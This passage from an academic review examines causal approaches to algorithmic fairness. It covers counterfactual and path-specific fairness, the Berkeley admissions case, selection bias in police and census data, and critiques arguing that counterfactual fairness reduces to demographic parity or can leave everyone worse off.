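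Chikahara tested the method on simulated data, where unfairness can be measured with the true model. In 20 linear data sets with 45 variables each, average unfairness was 0.020, compared with 0.081 for an unconstrained predictor, while prediction error rose from 0.554 to 0.669. The method's unfairness varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.036. On a German credit data set, unfairness fell from 0.173 to 0.065 with almost no loss of accuracy, but that measurement relied on a graph from earlier work.

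Weighting the candidates by plausibility, as Russell and colleagues suggested for very long lists, is less pessimistic but depends on the weights. Li and colleagues tested how wrong weights can affect recourse. They simulated 500 people who had received unfavourable decisions and looked for advice that would work in graphs that together held at least 80% of the weight. With equal weights on all 20 graphs, the method found advice for 205 people, and it worked for 162 of them. They then put 80% of the weight on one wrong graph, chosen because it exaggerated the benefits of acting. The method now found advice for 258 people, but it worked for only 38.

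This was a stress test, so it gives little evidence of how often realistic weights would mislead. When the true graph had 80% of the weight, the method found advice for 236 people, and the advice worked for all of them. But a user who didn't know the true graph would see only the number of recommendations, which was highest when the weights were worst. Weighted penalties for unfairness carry a similar risk, since a predictor could be fair in the heavily weighted worlds and still be very unfair in the true one.

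Another approach, called partial identification, is to work out the full range of answers that the data and assumptions allow. In the test-score example, suppose people agree only that membership of group 1 adds between zero and two points. For the applicant with A = 0 and a score of 5, the counterfactual prediction of 0.5(X − A) then lies between 2 and 3.

In 2024, Silva called the paper, which he co-wrote, "an early but primitive example" of work on partial identification and pointed to "far more interesting work" since. The description fits because the 2017 method checks a few points in the range instead of calculating its limits. In this example, checking the worlds with zero and two points is enough because the prediction changes steadily in between. With a neural network, the largest gap could lie between the listed worlds, and the method would miss it. Su (2026), in *Counterfactual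 Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs*, calculates bounds on counterfactual quantities when the graph is only partly known, using a local algorithm that avoids listing every possible graph.

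## The argument that fairness needs explicit causal assumptions

Every method described so far depends on causal assumptions that somebody could dispute, so it would be simpler to judge fairness without any. Loftus and colleagues argue in their 2018 overview that this rarely works. Their argument has four steps:

1. It is unfair for people to have different outcomes because of factors outside their control.
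2. The same data can fit different causal stories, which lead to different verdicts.
3. Choosing what to adjust for, for instance by comparing only people with the same job, usually assumes one of these stories already.
4. People should therefore state their story, so that others can criticise it.

The first step is a moral claim, and the word "because" makes it a causal one too. Loftus and colleagues note that many philosophers of equality reason this way. They also cite experiments in which most participants favoured redistribution depending on how much control people had over their outcomes. Someone could avoid the argument by defining fairness only as equal approval rates, which can be measured without causal assumptions. But that person would have to accept that the bank is fair when it picks good borrowers from one group and careless ones from another.

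On the third step, Loftus and colleagues concede that a model without any causal language can produce identical predictions, but they argue that whoever designed it probably had causal reasons for choosing the adjustments.

### Berkeley admissions in 1973

In autumn 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44.3% of the men and 34.6% of the women who applied for graduate study. Individual departments made the decisions, and within them men and women did about equally well. The gap arose because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. For example, suppose a university has two departments, one that admits 60% of its applicants and one that admits 20%, regardless of sex. If 60% of men and 37% of women apply to the first and the rest to the second, the university admits 44% of men and about 35% of women.

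This clears the university only if choice of department is a fair path from gender to admission. Someone who regards the choice as free will say that it is. The statistician Peter Bickel and two colleagues, who first analysed the records, cleared the admissions committees but not society. They wrote that women were "shunted by their socialisation and education" towards crowded and poorly funded fields. Both sides can agree on the admission rates and the causal arrows but disagree about which arrows are acceptable.

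Ordinary counterfactual fairness can't express this disagreement, because it forbids gender from influencing the prediction by any route. Path-specific fairness forbids only the routes someone has labelled unfair. Loftus and colleagues illustrate it with a version of the Berkeley case in which gender and department both affect an applicant's funding. They allow gender's influence through department, but not its direct influence on funding or on the prediction.

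As an invented example, suppose men get three units more funding than women in the same department, and a woman applying to English has 12 units. The relevant counterfactual changes only the unfair effects of her gender. She still applies to English, even if she would have chosen engineering as a man, but her funding rises to 15 units. A predictor that uses raw funding fails the test because its input changes. One that uses her department and subtracts three units from men's funding passes.

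All of this assumes that no hidden factor influences both choice of department and admission. The statistician William Kruskal objected to that assumption in the 1970s, and *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) takes up his objection. Technical skill, for example, might lead people to apply to engineering and also help them get in. If the women who applied there were more skilled on average than the men, equal admission rates would conceal discrimination against women.

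Bhadane and colleagues derive a test that allows for such hidden factors. Suppose sex has no direct influence on admission, and nothing else in the model influences sex. Then the share of all applicants a given department would admit if they applied there is the same for men and women, and so is the share it would reject. Men who apply there and get in are part of the first share, and women who apply there and are rejected are part of the second. The percentage of all men who apply there and get in, plus the percentage of all women who apply there and are rejected, therefore cannot exceed 100. If 70% of all men applied to one department and got in, while 60% of all women applied to it and were rejected, the department must have discriminated.

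Data from the six largest departments passed the test, as did all of the million samples the researchers drew from their estimated distribution. But passing doesn't establish fairness, and Bhadane and colleagues conclude that the question is "undecidable" from these data. The test is also very easy to pass when applicants are spread over many departments. If no department attracts more than half of either sex, the two figures cannot add up to more than 100, however unfair the committees are.

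Allowing for one hidden common cause changes the conclusion from "no discrimination" to "impossible to tell", which supports the second step of the overview's argument. It also shows how easily assumptions go unstated. Loftus and colleagues' own diagram of the Berkeley case doesn't include such a cause, and they don't discuss whether there might be one.

### Police stops and selected data

The Berkeley records covered everyone who applied, but police records of drug searches cover only the people whom officers chose to stop. Loftus and colleagues note that if these records show an association between race and drug possession, at least two causal explanations fit. In one, race influences possession, for instance through economic status, and stops are unrelated to race or possession. In the other, race does not influence possession, but officers decide whom to stop based on race and some unrecorded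 sign associated with drugs.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of the people in each of two groups carry drugs. In each group, a fifth of people look nervous, and 30% of them carry drugs, compared with 5% of the rest. If officers stop only nervous people in the first group but stop people at random in the second, they will find drugs on 30% of those they stop in the first group and 10% in the second. A police force could cite these figures as a reason to concentrate on the first group.

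The direction of the error depends on how officers discriminate. If they stop members of the first group at random and members of the second only when they look nervous, the figures are reversed, and the group that faces indiscriminate stops looks more law-abiding. So the feedback loop that Loftus and colleagues describe, in which discriminatory stops produce data that justify more of them, is possible but not automatic. Searching a random sample of everyone would settle the matter, which no number of existing records can do.

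Selection is also a problem for the causal methods themselves. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, point out that almost all the causal models in this literature, including those in "When Worlds Collide", assume that the background variables are independent of one another and that nothing in the model influences A. In the law school data, this implies that if the male applicants had been born female, they would as a group have had the same grades and test scores as the actual female applicants. A randomised trial would justify such an assumption, but law school applicants are not a random sample. In the 1950s, for example, most men at college would probably not have gone if they had been born female, so they would have had no college grades.

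The assumption fails in the Adult data set, a common benchmark made from census records. The data set includes only people who worked at least some hours and earned more than $100 a year. The paper's figures imply that men were about 2.1 times as likely as women to be included. For the usual models to be correct, each woman's chance of inclusion would have to be about 2.1 times as high had she been born male. That is impossible for a woman in the census who met the conditions, because her chance of inclusion was already 1.

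Fawkes and colleagues argue that when such a model is wrong, a predictor that is counterfactually fair under it guarantees only demographic parity in the sample. They add that selection can make path-specific effects, like those in the Berkeley example, impossible to calculate from the data.

Silva agrees that selection is a serious problem but disputes an example from Fawkes and colleagues, in which a law school applicant has a disability that halves the time available for study. Fawkes and colleagues say that a counterfactually fair predictor would treat this exceptional person as average. Silva replies that if nobody would score lower without the disability, the predictor will rate this applicant at least as highly as a non-disabled applicant with the same score. Silva's argument is right about the direction of the correction but does not guarantee its size. Suppose the disability lowers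 the score of everyone who has it by four points, but only the strongest disabled students apply, so the gap between disabled and non-disabled applicants is one point. A model fitted to applicants would then add back one point instead of four.

### Why the authors want counterfactuals about individuals

Interventional fairness is a less demanding approach that compares only what happens to groups when A changes. Loftus and colleagues reject it as insufficient, with the counterexample of a predictor that treats every individual differently depending on A. In the table, U is 0 for half the people in each group and 1 for the other half. The second predictor, added here for comparison, ignores A.

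| | Flipping predictor, A = 0 | Flipping predictor, A = 1 | Predictor that ignores A, A = 0 | Predictor that ignores A, A = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| U = 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both predictors give a positive result to 50% of people, whichever value A has. But changing A reverses the first predictor's result for every person and the second's for no one. If U is unobserved, even an ideal experiment that assigned A at random would find 50% positive results in both groups for both predictors. Each person would have only one value of A in the experiment, so its results could not distinguish the two predictors.

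If the predictor is a program and U is one of its recorded inputs, an auditor can detect the flip by running the program twice. The untestable part is usually earlier in the causal chain, in how a person's own features would have changed. If a test score behaved like the first predictor, an auditor couldn't detect the flip, because no one can rerun the applicant's life.

Comparing people with the same recorded features doesn't help if the protected attribute A influences those features. A man and a woman may have equal funding, but either might have had a different amount if their gender had been different.

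Individual counterfactuals therefore rest on some assumptions that cannot be tested. Loftus and colleagues accept this, and even allow that one can justifiably treat the existence of counterfactuals as a metaphysical question. They defend using individual counterfactuals anyway because people commonly understand fairness as something owed to individuals. Methods that avoid structural equations have drawbacks too, because they discard information from variables on unfair paths and often still assume that certain counterfactuals are independent of each other.

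They also recommend giving hidden variables a concrete meaning, such as a student's knowledge, so that others can dispute the claim. A later study might measure the variable and prove the model wrong. This hope is reasonable but limited, because an equation is fully testable only when it has no hidden causes. Where people still disagree about the equations, the overview points to multi-world fairness.

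### Whether counterfactual fairness is only demographic parity

There is little reason to make causal assumptions if they make no practical difference. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) offer two proofs that such assumptions make none. First, in the usual models the hidden variable U is independent of the protected attribute A, so a predictor based on U has the same distribution in every group and satisfies demographic parity. Second, any predictor that satisfies demographic parity is independent of A, so one can define U as its output, and the predictor is counterfactually fair in the resulting model.

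Rosenblatt and Witter also compared three algorithms from "Counterfactual Fairness" with simple benchmarks, one of which just rescales each group's outcomes to the same average and spread. Two benchmarks did better on fairness, accuracy and speed. However, one of the three algorithms was fairness through unawareness, which they substituted for the original because they thought variables unaffected by A were too rare to use.

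Silva accepts the first proof for the simplest kind of counterfactual fairness, but not the second. Calling a predictor's output U does not make it a cause of anything. His counterexample applies the same kind of rescaling to a test score, so that each applicant's prediction is their distance from their own group's average, measured in standard deviations. This satisfies demographic parity. If an applicant is one standard deviation above their group's average, their expected position in the other group would be ρ standard deviations above that group's average, where ρ is the correlation between the scores a person would get with each value of A. If ρ is 1, they keep their position and the predictor is counterfactually fair. If ρ is 0, their real position gives no information about their counterfactual one. If ρ is −1, everyone above their group's average would have been below average in the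 other group, as with the flipping predictor. Nobody is observed with both values of A, so ρ cannot be determined from the data.

The equivalence therefore holds only under strong causal assumptions, as Silva set out to show. Rosenblatt and Witter partly anticipate this by saying that they consider the case where one may build a causal model of one's choice. But if people may choose any model, they can certify any predictor with demographic parity as fair, which is a good reason to make them defend their models. The equivalence also does not extend to path-specific fairness. In the Berkeley admissions example, someone who accepts choice of department as a fair path will accept unequal admission rates, which demographic parity forbids.

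Their criticism of practice is harder to dismiss. Together with the findings on selection, it suggests that many predictors described as counterfactually fair may offer little more than demographic parity.

### Whether sex and race can be causes

In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) agree that researchers should state their theories openly, but they object to the kind of theory that causal graphs require. A graph with arrows from sex to department choice and from sex to admission represents these as separate mechanisms, so that one can change while the other stays the same. This property, called modularity, allows a path-specific calculation to hold department fixed while changing gender elsewhere.

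Their analogy is with religion. Attending Sunday Mass and believing in the resurrection are part of what the category "Catholic" is, rather than effects of it, just as two hydrogen atoms are part of a water molecule. One could draw a graph in which being Catholic causes both, set everyone's attendance to Saturday services at a synagogue, and calculate the remaining effects of Catholicism. But a religion without the Mass or the resurrection would not be Catholicism as we know it.

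Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex as a social status works similarly. Part of what it means to be a woman in our society is that people expect women to prefer some subjects to others. If sex were only a bodily trait, like attached earlobes, rejecting applicants because of it might be irrational or unkind, but it would not be the special wrong of discrimination. So the "direct effect" of sex, with all its social consequences removed, leaves out what makes discrimination objectionable. They propose diagramming what constitutes a social category before arguing about fairness.

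Loftus and colleagues give a partial answer in the overview. They say a counterfactual can be read "solely as comparing two hypothetical individuals" with the same background variables and different values of A, so it need not mean changing anyone's race. This avoids the puzzle of how to intervene on race, but someone still has to decide which traits the two individuals share and which come with A, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection is about that decision.

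Silva replies more combatively in a footnote. He uses the phrase "old favorite zombie" for the argument that no aspect of race can be a cause because race has many components and no single intervention could control them all. He is right that the conclusion doesn't follow. Researchers can manipulate an employer's perception of race, for instance, and Nilforoshan and colleagues mention experiments that did so by changing the names on job applications. But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make a different claim, which is that the supposed effects of sex are among its components.

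*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2024) offers a more constructive response. Loftus is also the first author of the overview. The paper uses backtracking counterfactuals, which leave the protected attribute and all the equations unchanged, to work out what else would have had to be different for a person to get another outcome, rather than what would have happened if the person's race had been different.

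In their example, an employer makes an offer to anyone who is qualified or belongs to the majority. A rejected minority applicant could have got an offer only by being qualified, whereas a majority applicant gets one either way. If half of each group are qualified, half of the majority applicants with offers are unqualified, but none of the minority applicants with offers are. Comparing what each group needs for an offer reveals the discrimination without imagining anyone in a different group.

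This approach does not need modularity, so it avoids the main objection. But it still needs a causal model, and users must decide which characteristics a person could have changed. Bynum and colleagues also acknowledge that it remains an open question whether the recorded qualifications measure only what matters morally or also reflect unequal access to resources. The Berkeley dispute about department choice involves the same question.

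### Fair rules that leave everyone worse off

A policy can satisfy a formal definition of fairness and still have bad results. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider a college whose decision makers all want more graduates and may also value diversity, though they disagree about how much. They prove that, under mild conditions and for almost every possible distribution of applicants, any admissions policy that satisfies path-specific fairness has an alternative that all of these decision makers would prefer. The result also covers ordinary counterfactual fairness, which is a special case of path-specific fairness.

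This is because the policies that best serve such preferences admit everyone above a cutoff, with a separate cutoff for each group. Moving one cutoff per group almost never satisfies a fairness constraint, which has to hold across many kinds of applicants at once. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, the best counterfactually fair policy was the lottery described earlier, which gives everyone the same chance of admission. Another policy would have produced more graduates and admitted more students from the disadvantaged group.

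In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) extend the criticism to statistical criteria and argue that designers should weigh the consequences of each policy instead of imposing formal definitions. They analyze only exact constraints, but they believe the spirit of the criticism also applies to approximate ones, which would include the tolerance in "When Worlds Collide".

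Silva's distinction between predictions and decisions is a partial reply. Counterfactual fairness constrains a prediction, such as a student's expected grades, and a college can then combine predictions with other aims, such as a minimum intake from poorer backgrounds. He admits that the abstract of "Counterfactual Fairness" blurred the two. The lottery result still applies, though, because the same proof works for a prediction that uses only the recorded features. The stronger reply is that "everyone" in the theorem covers only people who judge a policy by which students it admits. It excludes anyone who thinks an applicant is wronged when race affects their chances, whatever the overall results.

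The objection therefore challenges using causal fairness as a binding rule for decisions, not the claim that judging fairness requires causal assumptions. Nilforoshan and colleagues say that aiming for good outcomes "inherently demands causal reasoning", since a college must estimate how admission would change each applicant's chance of graduating. Loftus and colleagues say they have not modelled whether fair predictions would eventually reduce the underlying inequality.

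Silva raises a similar worry about a business owner who faces prejudice from local customers. A counterfactually fair predictor may help the owner get a loan, but the prejudice still makes the business more likely to fail, and the owner may end up in debt. He suggests that governments or charities could share the losses if the business fails.
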